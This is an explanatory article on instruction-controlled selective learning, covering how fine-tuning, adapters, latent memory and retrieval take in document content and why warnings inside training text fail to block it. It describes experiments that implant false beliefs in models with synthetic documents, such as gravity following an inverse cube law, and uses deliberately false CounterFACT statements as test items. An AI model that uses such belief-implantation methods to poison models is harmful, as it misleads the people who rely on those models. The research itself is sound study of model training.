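# Instruction-controlled selective learning in language models

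## Telling a model what to learn from a document

Instruction-controlled selective learning is the task of updating a language model from a document while following plain-language instructions about what to learn and what to ignore. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, introduce the problem with the example of a medical practice that deploys an AI agent to support patients after surgery. The practice has years of transcripts of calls between nurses and patients, and its doctors want the agent to learn from them when to escalate to a human and when to answer alone. They don't want the agent's answers to include dosing and procedures from those calls that are now out of date. The doctors also want the agent to learn the billing and procedural facts in the practice's internal protocols, but not their technical tone.

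The doctors know what they want the system to learn from each kind of document, but they have no way to tell it. Bennett and colleagues propose attaching a learning instruction to every document that arrives. For a call transcript, the instruction might be to learn when the nurse brings in a doctor, with the added line "do not learn any medication dosing from this document". The nurse's escalation decisions are the permitted content, and the dosing is the excluded content. An update is any lasting change that the document makes to later answers. A probe is a question that a tester asks afterwards to check whether the system learned a given item. A leak is an answer that uses excluded content.

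### Tokens, weights and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers repeatedly updates that vector using the tokens before it. The intermediate vectors are called hidden states. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. After the words "Jesper Olsen plays in the position of", a model with some knowledge of football should put much of the probability on "midfielder".

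The numbers that govern all this computation are the model's weights. During training the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the training loss adds up how badly it did:

L = − Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

An optimiser then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. Pretraining repeats this over a very large body of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set, such as the clinic's transcripts. The sum has a term for each token but none for what a reader wanted from the document, so it counts a sentence about dosing the same way as a sentence about escalation.

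Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which is expensive for a large model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper way: freeze the original weights and train a small addition beside them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W with k rows and d columns. As *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant of the method, sets out, the layer with its adapter computes

y = Wx + BAx

where A has r rows and d columns, B has k rows and r columns, and the rank r is far smaller than k or d. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers to train, against nearly 17 million in W. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the need for GPU memory by a factor of three. Once training ends, an engineer can add the product BA into W,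 after which the model runs as fast as before, or keep the adapter as a separate part that can come off again. The choice matters for selective learning, because merging mixes what the document contributed with everything else in W.

### Four places where a document can leave its effect

The first place to store what a model learns is its weights, through full fine-tuning or an adapter. The effect lasts until someone trains the model again or detaches the adapter, but no single weight corresponds to a particular sentence. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, groups weights with caches and memory modules inside the model, and reports that this family has the weakest support for auditing and deletion.

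A document can also change a latent memory, a store of vectors that the model consults alongside its fixed weights. *MEMORYLLM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds one to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, giving each of the model's 32 layers a pool of 7,680 vectors, about a billion numbers in all. To store a new text, the model processes it together with the last few vectors of each layer's pool and turns the final hidden states at that layer into new memory vectors. These replace an equal number of randomly chosen older vectors, so earlier content fades gradually. Every token of a later question can draw on the whole pool. Wang and colleagues made nearly a million updates and saw no loss in the model's functioning. *M+* (2025) extends the design with a larger long-term memory.

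A retrieval store keeps text outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches the store for the passages closest to each new question and copies them into the prompt. It often finds them by comparing vectors that represent the question and each passage. For comparison, Bennett and colleagues used a version that stores every document with its learning instruction and fetches up to four of these pairs for each question. An operator can open such a store, read it and delete a line. For this reason, Han and colleagues say external stores offer the strongest support for provenance, permissions and deletion logs.

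The remaining option is in-context learning (ICL), which places the document before the question in the prompt and changes nothing else. While the model runs, it keeps the prompt's hidden states in a cache. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes this cache as short-term memory, which preserves detail well but grows with every token and is limited to the context window. The document affects later conversations only if the surrounding software saves the text and sends it again. Bennett and colleagues' ICL system does this by keeping a growing list of documents and instructions and putting the whole list in the prompt.

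Researchers draw these boundaries differently. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level, parametric and latent memory, which puts prompts and text stores close together. MEMORYLLM is harder to classify. Zhoubian and colleagues list it as a persistent latent memory pool, *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) classifies it as parametric memory, and Wang and colleagues, who built it, describe the pool as self-updating parameters. For selective learning, the label matters less than which values change when a document arrives. In MEMORYLLM, the pool changes while the weights around it stay fixed, and "latent memory" is a reasonable name for that.

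### The problem as a formula

Bennett and colleagues write M_t for the state of the memory after t documents. Document D_t arrives with its instruction I_t, and the system computes

M_t = U(M_(t−1), I_t, D_t)

The write step, U, takes the old memory, the instruction and the document, and returns a new memory. In the read step, which happens between documents, the model answers a user's question q from the distribution p(y | q, M_t), where y is the answer. The read step doesn't take the document or the instruction as input, so they can affect the answer only through M_t.

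The definition doesn't specify what M consists of. Bennett and colleagues have vectors in mind, and their system changes MEMORYLLM's write step so that it takes in the instruction along with the document. But M could also be a growing list of documents and instructions. In that case, U only appends both texts without selecting anything, and the model has to apply the instruction later, at the read step, when the excluded content is still available. M could even stand for the weights of a model being fine-tuned, though this stretches the notation.

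To say what a good U is, the paper sums a loss over later probes:

L = Σ_t Σ_((q,y) ∈ Q_t) ℓ(y, p(· | q, M_t))

Q_t is a set of probes with their correct answers, and it may include questions about documents from much earlier in the sequence. The inner loss ℓ is typically the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Some probes ask about permitted content, such as when a patient with a fever after keyhole gallbladder surgery should see a surgeon. Others ask about excluded content, such as an outdated dose, and their correct answer is the one the model would have given without the transcript. Both kinds are included in the same sum and differ only in their y. Training adjusts the parameters of the model and of U to make L small on average over many sequences of documents and instructions.

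Fine-tuning on a transcript with the next-token loss trains the model to reproduce the transcript, while L trains it to answer later questions as the instruction requires. However, L has no term that measures the contents of M_t directly. If M_t contains the old dose but the dose never affects an answer, it scores as well as a memory without the dose, so probes of this kind cannot distinguish the two.

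Ordinary memory systems are a special case of the same formula, in which the instruction I_t is the same for every t. U then depends only on the old memory and the new document. The update rule in MEMORYLLM has this form, since it takes only the memory pool and a new text. The constant instruction isn't written down anywhere, but the training implies it. In one training task, Wang and colleagues wrote the first part of a document into the pool and had the model predict the second part, which amounts to an instruction to keep whatever helps to continue the text.

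### One document, four questions

A small example makes the demand concrete. It draws on CounterFACT, a dataset of 21,918 factual statements that researchers paired with deliberately false answers in order to test the editing of single facts. The falsehood is useful: a model that places Angola in Antarctica almost certainly took that from the document and not from its pretraining. Take a document with three lines:

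- Angola is in Antarctica.
- Jesper Olsen plays as quarterback.
- Honda makes the Nintendo e-Reader.

The learning instruction is to learn only the facts about continents. A system that follows it should then answer four probes like this:

| Probe | Right answer | Telltale wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which continent is Angola in? | Antarctica | Africa: the permitted fact did not get in |
| What position does Jesper Olsen play? | Midfielder | Quarterback: a leak |
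| Which company makes the Nintendo e-Reader? | Nintendo | Honda: a leak |
| Which continent is Kenya in? | Africa | Antarctica: the update spread too far |

The document does not mention Kenya, but the test includes it because Kenya and Angola share the same true answer, and a clumsy update that moves Angola to Antarctica may also move other African countries. Correct answers on such neighbouring facts measure specificity. The two middle rows measure selectivity, which is how often the model answers questions about excluded content as if it had not seen the document. A system that stores everything gets Angola right but fails both middle rows, while one that stores nothing passes every row except the first. Tests therefore have to combine the rows, since success on one alone proves little.

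If the document stays the same but the instruction changes to "learn only the facts about sports", the right answer about Olsen becomes "quarterback", and the answer about Angola goes back to "Africa". A system with a fixed instruction has the same memory after either request, so it gives the same answer about Olsen both times and must be wrong once. Improving how it reads or compresses documents can't change that. Bennett and colleagues assigned instructions to documents at random in their fact tests so that a model could not guess from the document alone what to keep.

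In their ICL comparison, Bennett and colleagues prompt the model to respond "as if you had never seen this document". The strict standard for judging its response is the answer it gave before seeing the document. If the model already believed that Olsen, a midfielder, was a goalkeeper, it should still answer "goalkeeper", but a test that checks answers against the true facts would count this as an error. True facts are a convenient substitute for the model's earlier answers when the model already knew them.

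### Ignoring, refusing, disbelieving and deleting

People who say a model should not learn something may mean any of four things, and the Olsen line shows that these are very different. If the model ignores the line, it keeps answering "midfielder".

Bennett and colleagues also test instructions to refuse, which tell a model to learn a document but reply "Sorry" to any question about, say, its sports facts. A model that obeys has to remember not to answer questions about Olsen's position, so the document is meant to affect its behavior. In a clinic, a patient who asks about a dose should get the current one from the protocol documents, and a refusal would withhold it.

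Treating the line as false differs from ignoring it, because the model still learns something from the line. It would have to become less likely to say "quarterback" than it was before it saw the document, or be able to report that the document got Olsen's position wrong. This can do harm when the excluded content is correct. Some of the doses in the old calls may still be in force, and a model that treated them all as errors would start rejecting correct information it already had. If it were instructed to ignore them instead, that knowledge would stay as it was.

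Deletion concerns content the model has already learned. Suppose the clinic fine-tuned its model on the raw transcripts last year and now wants the dosing information removed. This is called machine unlearning. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term, sets a strict standard that compares the model with one retrained on the training data D without a specified subset F, the forget set. Meeting this standard is difficult. According to *SoK* (2025), a study of unlearning in language models, true removal often requires changing all the parameters, which is hard to scale and may make the model less useful, and complete erasure is hard to guarantee. A more practical alternative is suppression, in which the developer intervenes in the input, hidden states or output scores to keep the content out of the model's responses. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024)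 warns against treating removal and suppression as interchangeable, because this causes confusion about what unlearning methods can achieve for legal compliance.

There is a case for using the word more loosely. *Position* grants that developers have good practical reasons to reduce what a model says about a person or a hazard, often without access to the training data, and that "making the model forget" is a natural way to describe this. It objects that such goals depend on someone's choice of what the model should say, while dataset deletion has an objective reference point. A learning instruction involves both a choice and a reference point. The clinic chooses what to exclude and describes it in ordinary words, but the result can then be compared with the same system after an update from a transcript with the dosing passages cut out. An instruction that works at the write step makes later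 removal unnecessary, but if it fails and the update went into the weights, the clinic is left with the unlearning problem.

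## Why ordinary fine-tuning takes in the excluded content

Suppose the clinic takes the simplest route and fine-tunes its model on the transcripts, with the learning instruction pasted at the top of each one. The next-token loss then splits into two sums. Write I for the instruction, P for the positions of the permitted tokens and E for the positions of the excluded ones:

L = − Σ_(i ∈ P) log p(x_i | I, x_1, …, x_(i−1)) − Σ_(i ∈ E) log p(x_i | I, x_1, …, x_(i−1))

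The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇L = − Σ_(i ∈ P) ∇log p(x_i | I, …) − Σ_(i ∈ E) ∇log p(x_i | I, …)

The two sums have the same sign and weight, so an optimiser that steps against ∇L raises the probability of the tokens that state the old dose and the tokens about escalation in the same way. The instruction appears only to the right of the bar, as context for each prediction. It doesn't delete the second sum, shrink it or reverse its sign.

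At each position in a document, a language model computes a score called a logit for every candidate token, then converts these scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a candidate's logit is p − 1 if the candidate is the document's token and p otherwise, where p is the candidate's current probability. A training step therefore raises the document's token in proportion to how improbable it was, and lowers each rival in proportion to how probable it was. If the model gives "midfielder" a high probability after Jesper Olsen's name but the document has "quarterback", the step strongly raises the logit for "quarterback" and lowers the one for "midfielder". When the document's token already had a high probability, the logits hardly change. An unfamiliar dose in an old transcript therefore gets a stronger push than the routine phrases around it.

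A model that follows instructions well in conversation still fails to follow an instruction not to learn part of a document. In conversation the instruction shapes the model's reply, but in this kind of fine-tuning the model doesn't write one. The software feeds in the document, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that come next, and passes the gradient to an optimiser, which has no access to the meaning of the text. An engineer can drop chosen tokens from the loss, a technique called masking that the next section covers, but then the engineer's software excludes the content and the instruction at the top of the document is redundant.

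### A toy case

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model has only two parameters, w and v. The logit of an excluded fact is w when the instruction is absent and w + v when it is present, and the probability of the fact is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). Initially, w = −2.2 and v = 0, so the model gives the fact a probability of 0.10 with or without the instruction.

Suppose we now train the model on a document that contains the instruction and then the fact. The prediction depends on the sum of w and v, so the gradient of the loss is the same for both, p − 1 = −0.9. One step at a learning rate of 1 adds 0.9 to each.

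| Stage of training | w | v | Probability with the instruction | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After one step | −1.3 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| After two steps | −0.7 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Once the loss is nearly zero | 1.2 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The last column matters most, because a patient who asks about a dose next month won't include the learning instruction. One training step raised the probability of the excluded fact from 0.10 to 0.21. Training on the same document without the instruction would also have raised it to 0.21, because w would have increased by the same 0.9.

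With more training the instruction does have some effect. Each step adds equally to w and v, so v accounts for half of the total change in the logit. Without the instruction in the document, training to a probability of 0.99 would have put all of that change into w, and the model would have given the fact in answer to later questions with probability 0.99 instead of 0.77. Obeying the instruction would still require all of the change to go into v, leaving w at −2.2. That solution would fit the document just as well, since the loss depends only on w + v, but no term in the loss favours it and gradient descent from this starting point doesn't reach it.

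A real model has billions of weights, but a similar calculation holds for any one of its layers if the others stay fixed. Let h_i be the layer's input at position i of the training document, δ_i the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there, and η the learning rate. If h′ is the layer's input when a user later asks a question, one training step changes the layer's output for that question by

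−η Σ_i δ_i (h_i · h′)

The dot product measures how much the two inputs overlap. The instruction can change h_i, and therefore how much of the update carries over to questions asked without it. In the toy case, the training input is (1, 1), the later question is (1, 0), and the overlap is 1. If the instruction had entered the toy model as a 3 instead of a 1, v would have accounted for far more of the change, and training to 0.99 in small steps would have left the probability without the instruction at 0.18. The argument from the loss shows that nothing in ordinary fine-tuning makes a model obey the instruction, but how much a particular instruction reduces the carry-over depends on the model and has to be measured by experiment.

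### Training on text that carries a warning

Programming tutorials often show insecure code with a warning not to use it. To test how fine-tuning on such material affects a model, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on four versions of it, each mixed with clean code. The first version presented the vulnerable code as correct, and the second surrounded it with labels such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". The third described the vulnerabilities in prose without any code, and the fourth mentioned them only in passing, in fiction or news. A control set contained only secure code. The test prompts asked for ordinary functions, such as database queries, that a programmer could write safely or unsafely.

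| Training material | Outputs with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% |
| Vulnerable code, no warning | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Prose descriptions only | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made little difference, and the gap of 6.6 points between the second and third rows was not statistically significant. The two may still differ. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which would fit a test of about 30 outputs per condition, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference of 20 points. The difference from the original model is much too large to be explained by sample size. However, these results come from a single-author preprint that tested one small model on one kind of content.

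Every output from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning, because the model had learned to write "DO NOT USE" and then the insecure code. The loss explains this too, because the warning's tokens had their own terms in the sum. Training therefore made the model more likely to produce the warning, which then made the insecure code more likely to follow. In the toy case, the model would supply the instruction itself and so move from the last column of the table to the one before it. A clinic that fine-tuned on the instruction along with the transcript could expect a similar side effect.

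In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with factual claims. They tried to implant false beliefs in a model, and wanted to know whether this would still work if the training documents were marked as false. For each falsehood, a language model wrote tens of thousands of news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents that took it for granted. In one set, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

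The researchers chose 24 falsehoods and sorted them by plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, and others misreported earlier news. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The last group, which they call egregious, contradicted basic knowledge and included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. To measure belief, they asked open questions and had another model judge whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. They also set tasks in which the falsehood mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven.

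When the falsehoods came without a disclaimer, the fine-tuned models adopted most of them. The models used them in the indirect tasks, and mostly kept to them even when told in a system prompt that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. An unmodified model with the falsehood in its prompt also gave the false answers, but it gave them up much more readily when told to scrutinise its beliefs. Instructions to disregard a claim were therefore much more effective when the claim was in the prompt than after the model had been fine-tuned on it.

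Slocum and colleagues then added disclaimers to the top of every document. One version stated that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both weakened the model's belief in the egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Another version, which opened by calling the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan", also failed to reduce belief outside the egregious group. The model could understand the disclaimers, since it readily recognised that such documents were false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy.

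Slocum and colleagues suggest that either the model doesn't use this ability during training, or it registers that the documents are false and absorbs their contents anyway. The argument from the loss is compatible with both explanations, because every false sentence still contributes its gradient. It is harder to say why disclaimers work on egregious falsehoods, though the toy case behaves similarly. If the excluded fact starts at a logit of −6, a probability of about 0.0025, then training with the instruction to 0.99 raises the probability without it to only 0.33, against 0.77 for the more plausible fact. The logit changes more in total, but the half that goes to w isn't enough to make up for the lower starting point. This isn't evidence that the same thing happens inside Llama, but it shows that a prefix can seem to work on absurd claims without the model treating it as an instruction.

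This pattern is a problem for the clinic because an outdated dose is plausible. It was once correct and looks like any other dose, and the model may have no strong prior belief against it. Disclaimers may therefore be least effective on the content that a user most needs to exclude.

The amount of text also matters. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the false beliefs typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, so a single sentence in one transcript would probably have a much weaker effect. But years of calls may repeat the same content thousands of times, and several passes over a smaller set of documents also worked well for implanting plausible claims. Making the adapter smaller doesn't offer much protection. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, did substantially worse than a rank-64 adapter after one pass, but it implanted the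 beliefs strongly after ten.

A prefix can also change when a model mentions a topic without changing what it believes about it. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone sometimes mentioned the implanted topic when answering distantly related questions. To reduce these mentions, Slocum and colleagues put a short fixed tag at the start of every document and left the tag out of the loss. The tag and the ordinary web pages together greatly reduced the mentions without strongly affecting belief. A tester who looked only for spontaneous mentions could easily conclude that the model had learned less than it had.

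One instruction did prevent the beliefs from forming. When the researchers trained the model on chats with a system prompt that told it to pretend the falsehood was true, it did not believe the falsehood when tested without the prompt. This prompt resembles those used to absorb unwanted traits, which a later section examines. A similar instruction at the top of a document, outside the chat format, reduced belief but didn't reliably prevent it.

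### Correcting the record afterwards

If a warning inside the document does so little, the clinic might instead let the model learn the old dose and then train it on the right one, but *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) suggests that this repairs less than it appears to. Researchers trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matched truthful documents. They tested each model with a direct question about the fact and with a game called Guess the Capital, in which a fixed procedure turns the model's factual answers into a scored choice of card. At a training dose of 1,000, the models trained on false documents answered the direct question falsely in 95.8–100% of cases. In the game, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthful controls.

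Training on truthful corrections restored the right answer but did not reverse the decisions based on the false one. A direct question alone would therefore have missed the remaining effect. The rise in the game was modest, so the damage left after correction in this setting is also limited. Still, learning something and then correcting it is not the same as never having learned it, which is what a learning instruction requires.

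The study also examined Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 that misleadingly inflated the number of arrests for arson. Models trained on the false posts kept asserting that police had arrested people for arson, even when they no longer gave the inflated number. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording produced claims about arrests even when the training text kept the count at 24. This makes it hard to pick out the excluded content in a document, because a false impression can come from the phrasing around a figure as well as from the figure. For example, a transcript with its dose corrected could still teach the model that nurses adjust doses over the phone.

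### "This is false" and "do not learn this"

None of these experiments used a learning instruction. Enkhbayar's labels are warnings to programmers not to use some code, and the disclaimers in *Believe It or Not* mark a document as false. Neither is an instruction to the model to ignore the content. As with the line about Olsen, ignoring content is different from disbelieving it, though for many of the falsehoods the two would be hard to tell apart because the model had already learned the truth.

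There is reason to think that "do not learn this" would do no better than a disclaimer. It would also be context for the same predictions, and every excluded token would still count toward the loss. A disclaimer also gives the model a reason to doubt the text, which may help when the text is already implausible. An instruction to ignore a true and plausible statement gives no such reason. But a disclaimer and an instruction put the model in different internal states, and the carry-over depends on those states. The pretend prompt shows that wording can matter a great deal. The experiments are therefore close evidence about learning instructions, but a direct test could still give a different result.

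### Teaching a model which sources to learn from

Ordinary fine-tuning can nevertheless teach a model to learn more from some texts than from others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, with a two-stage experiment first published in 2023. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each person's name with a random alias. A "definition" then linked an alias to a person by listing a tag, the alias and the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were also random strings, so they had no meaning that the model could know from pretraining.

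In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions mixed with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag were reliable, so if one introduced xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the other tag were unreliable, and the answers about an alias were never true of the person named in its definition. The definitions and the questions were in separate training examples, so the model had to connect them across documents.

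The second stage used new aliases and new people, and contained only definitions, with no questions from which the model could work out whether a definition was right. This time the definitions under both tags were correct. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases. If it had learned equally from both kinds of definition, it should have answered equally well for aliases defined under either tag.

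The model did better on aliases that the reliable tag had introduced. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant" and found them consistently over 20 runs with different random tags and aliases. The gap was wider when they asked for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's occupation or nationality. They named the effect implicit meta-learning. Nobody programmed the model to adjust its learning, but the first stage of training had changed its weights so that the same kind of training step had a different result.

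The losses on the training text were practically identical for the two tags, so the model became equally good at predicting definitions from either source and differed only in how it used them elsewhere. In terms of the toy case, w + v rose by the same amount for both tags, but less of the rise went into w for the unreliable one. An obedient model would need this kind of split. It also means that we can't tell from a falling loss on excluded text alone how much of that text will affect later answers.

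To look for a mechanism, Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed the gradient for a new definition and the gradient for questions about the same alias, before training on either. These gradients pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag. A training step on such a definition is therefore more likely to also improve the answers to its questions, much as the overlap h_i · h′ determines the carry-over in a single layer. The cause of this alignment is unclear. It may come from the noise of training on small batches, since the effect faded as the batches grew and practically vanished when each step used almost the whole dataset. However, overall performance also fell in those runs.

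The effect is far too unreliable to serve as an instruction that users can depend on. During the first stage, the model partly absorbed even the unreliable definitions, although this made its answers slightly worse than having no definition. The effect also depended on word order, appearing only when the person's name came last. When the researchers defined aliases with a third tag that the model had never seen, it answered direct questions about those aliases better than questions about aliases from the reliable source. They couldn't explain this result, which disappeared when they merged the two stages into one.

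In a small experiment from the same study, the researchers used tags closer to a plain-language instruction. They skipped the first stage and tagged statements with the words "is" and "is not", so the model had only its pretraining to tell the tags apart. The model learned the "is" statements better when tested on who an alias stood for, but showed no such advantage on questions about attributes such as the country where the person lived. Ordinary language therefore had some influence on what the model absorbed, but the effect was too weak to show up on questions that required applying the fact.

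The study repeated the main result with other language models, including LLaMA2-7B, with questions about films and books, and with an image classifier. The effect first became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a related 2024 finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that putting a fixed string in front of useful training documents made a model better at answering questions about them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) credits a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues with showing the same preference for reliable sources. It suggests that the model infers that one source is reliable because this accounts for outcomes it has seen that fit what that source said and contradict another.

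In a later test under more realistic conditions, the source mattered much less. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their synthetic documents to attribute false claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. These changes didn't affect how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some measures, but that revision changed more of the text, so the cause is uncertain. The findings about sources are consistent with the earlier result, because this model had no first stage in which famous institutions were right and invented ones wrong. They suggest that pretraining alone doesn't give a model a strong tendency to learn less from doubtful sources, at least for claims that thousands of documents repeat.

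Fine-tuning does not follow a learning instruction by default, because the loss includes every excluded token, and models still learned most of the content despite the warnings and disclaimers that researchers have tried. But earlier training can change how much a model learns from a given kind of text, and the two-stage experiment did this without changing the loss, so it would be too strong to say that fine-tuning cannot follow such an instruction. The effect was small and was shown only for two fixed tags. Nobody in these studies trained a model on many different instructions and then checked whether its weight updates followed a new one.

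The results of Bennett and colleagues cannot fill this gap either. Their reasons for avoiding fine-tuning are its cost, the need to have data before deployment, and catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge under repeated training. Two of their comparison systems, one with in-context learning and one with RAG, are fine-tuned, but only beforehand, on the same training data as their own system. Each test document then goes into the prompt or the retrieval store, and the weights stay fixed. Measuring the failure described here would require fine-tuning one copy of a model on each test document with its instruction and another copy on the document alone, then testing both with the same probes. The difference in selectivity between the two copies would show how much effect the instruction had.

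## Filtering the text, the tokens or the training targets before a weight update

A program or model can read a learning instruction before the weight update and change what the optimiser receives, since the optimiser can't read the instruction itself. It can change how much each token counts in the loss, rewrite the text, or change the answers used as training targets. For example, the earlier document places Angola in Antarctica, calls Jesper Olsen a quarterback and credits Honda with the Nintendo e-Reader. If the instruction is to learn only the facts about continents, token weighting keeps all three lines but counts only the one about Angola in the loss. Rewriting replaces the document with a new text about Angola alone. Distillation gives the instruction and the document to one copy of the model, then trains another copy to answer questions the same way without seeing either.

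### Weighting the loss token by token

A weighted loss multiplies each token's term by a number w_i:

L_w = − (1 / Σ_i w_i) Σ_i w_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

If every w_i is 1, this is the average loss of ordinary fine-tuning. For the continents instruction, a labeller, which could be a person or a language model, might give "Antarctica" a weight of 1 and every other token a weight of 0. Only one term of the gradient is then left:

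∇L_w = − ∇log p("Antarctica" | "Angola is in")

The loss has no term for "quarterback", so training on the document no longer pushes the model toward that false answer. The model's answer about Olsen may still change as a side effect, because all facts share the same weights.

The labeller has to judge whole statements rather than single words. In the line about the e-Reader, the false word, "Honda", comes first. If the labeller gave zero weight only to that word, "Nintendo e-Reader" would stay in the loss, and training would make that phrase more likely after "Honda makes the". A negative weight would also be a mistake, because it would push "quarterback" below its earlier probability. That amounts to disbelieving the line, when the instruction was to ignore it.

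Once the labeller has applied the instruction, the engineer should leave the instruction out of the training text. Otherwise, as in the toy case, part of what the model learns would depend on the instruction, and the model would recall the permitted fact less well when users ask about it without an instruction.

### Choosing tokens by usefulness

Two methods from 2024 choose the weights automatically. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) first tracked the loss of individual tokens while continuing to pretrain a model with about a billion parameters on mathematical web pages. The loss started low and stayed low for 51% of tokens, fell notably for only 26%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. Much of ordinary training therefore goes into tokens that the model has already learned or cannot learn.

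Their method trains a reference model on a smaller set of high-quality text, then scores every token of the large corpus by its excess loss:

excess loss = (loss under the model in training) − (loss under the reference model)

A high score means the reference model predicts the token well and the model in training does not yet. Tokens in the top 60% or 70% get a weight of 1, and the rest get 0. Compared with ordinary continued training, this weighting raised average accuracy on a set of mathematics tests by 16.5 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 10.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model trained on 10.5 billion selected tokens and came close to DeepSeekMath, a model of the same size that had trained on 500 billion.

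The rule would not help with the three false facts. Both a reference model trained on good text and the model in training assign a low probability to "quarterback" after Olsen's name, so the excess loss is small and the rule probably drops the token. But "Antarctica" after "Angola is in" gets a small excess loss for the same reason. The score depends on the two models and the text, not on the user's wishes. An engineer could train a separate reference model for each instruction, but that would be far more work than labelling the document.

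Seo, Lee and Yeo (2024), in *Train-Attention*, define the importance of a token as its expected usefulness for later tasks, and train a second model to predict it. They illustrate the problem with the sentence "The president of the US is Biden". Only the last word contains news, while training on the step from "The" to "president" teaches the model a false habit, since any noun may follow "The". Their weighting model, written φ, reads a document and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each token. It learns these weights in a loop:

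1. φ assigns weights to the tokens of a document D.
2. The base model, with parameters θ, takes one training step on the weighted loss, which gives θ′ = θ − α∇L_w(θ).
3. The updated model attempts a task that depends on D, such as naming the object of a fact that D states.
4. The task loss of θ′ flows back through the training step to φ, which shifts its weights in the direction that would have made the step more useful.
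5. The base model returns to θ, and the loop starts again with another document.

To test this, Seo and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on documents for 500 facts it had got wrong, and checked whether it kept 500 others it had got right. With token weights set by φ, the model learned 42.9% of the new facts after four passes through the documents and kept 89.8% of the old ones. With ordinary fine-tuning of the same adapter, it learned at most 11.5%, after sixteen passes, and kept 81.7%. With Rho-1's rule, it learned 14.1% and kept 82.2%. Part of φ's lead probably comes from the test design, because φ had been trained on tasks of the same form as the test and Rho-1's rule had not. Still, the result shows that the choice of tokens can matter much more than the number of passes.

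Neither method takes a user's instruction as input, so neither has tested token weighting under a learn-or-ignore instruction. Train-Attention could be extended to do so by having φ read the instruction as well as the document. The task in the third step would also need to include probes of excluded content, with the base model's earlier answers counted as correct. φ could then lower its loss only by giving the excluded statements little weight. If the instruction changed from "continents" to "sports", φ would have to move the weight from "Antarctica" to "quarterback".

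More recent work still weights tokens by how useful they are to learn. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss that counts only the tokens the model currently predicts wrongly. These tokens get a weight of 1 + λ, with λ between 0.2 and 1.5, and all others keep a weight of 1. The extra weight is meant to help the model learn names and numbers, which are hard to predict and often important later. This would do the opposite of what the clinic needs, since an outdated dose is such a number and would get extra weight.

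### Tokens that the loss skips but the model reads

A loss weight of zero removes a token from the loss but leaves it in the input. Rho-1, for example, feeds the full sequence into the model and drops only the loss terms of the unwanted tokens, so the model still uses those tokens as context when predicting later ones.

The order of the lines therefore matters. When the Angola line comes first, no excluded text precedes "Antarctica", and the other two lines have no influence on the gradient. If the Olsen line comes first, the model predicts "Antarctica" with "quarterback" in its context. That prediction depends on the hidden states at the Olsen line, so the gradient flows back through them. In the earlier formula for one layer, −η Σ_i δ_i (h_i · h′), the lower layers can have a nonzero δ_i at a masked position because a later, permitted token depends on that position.

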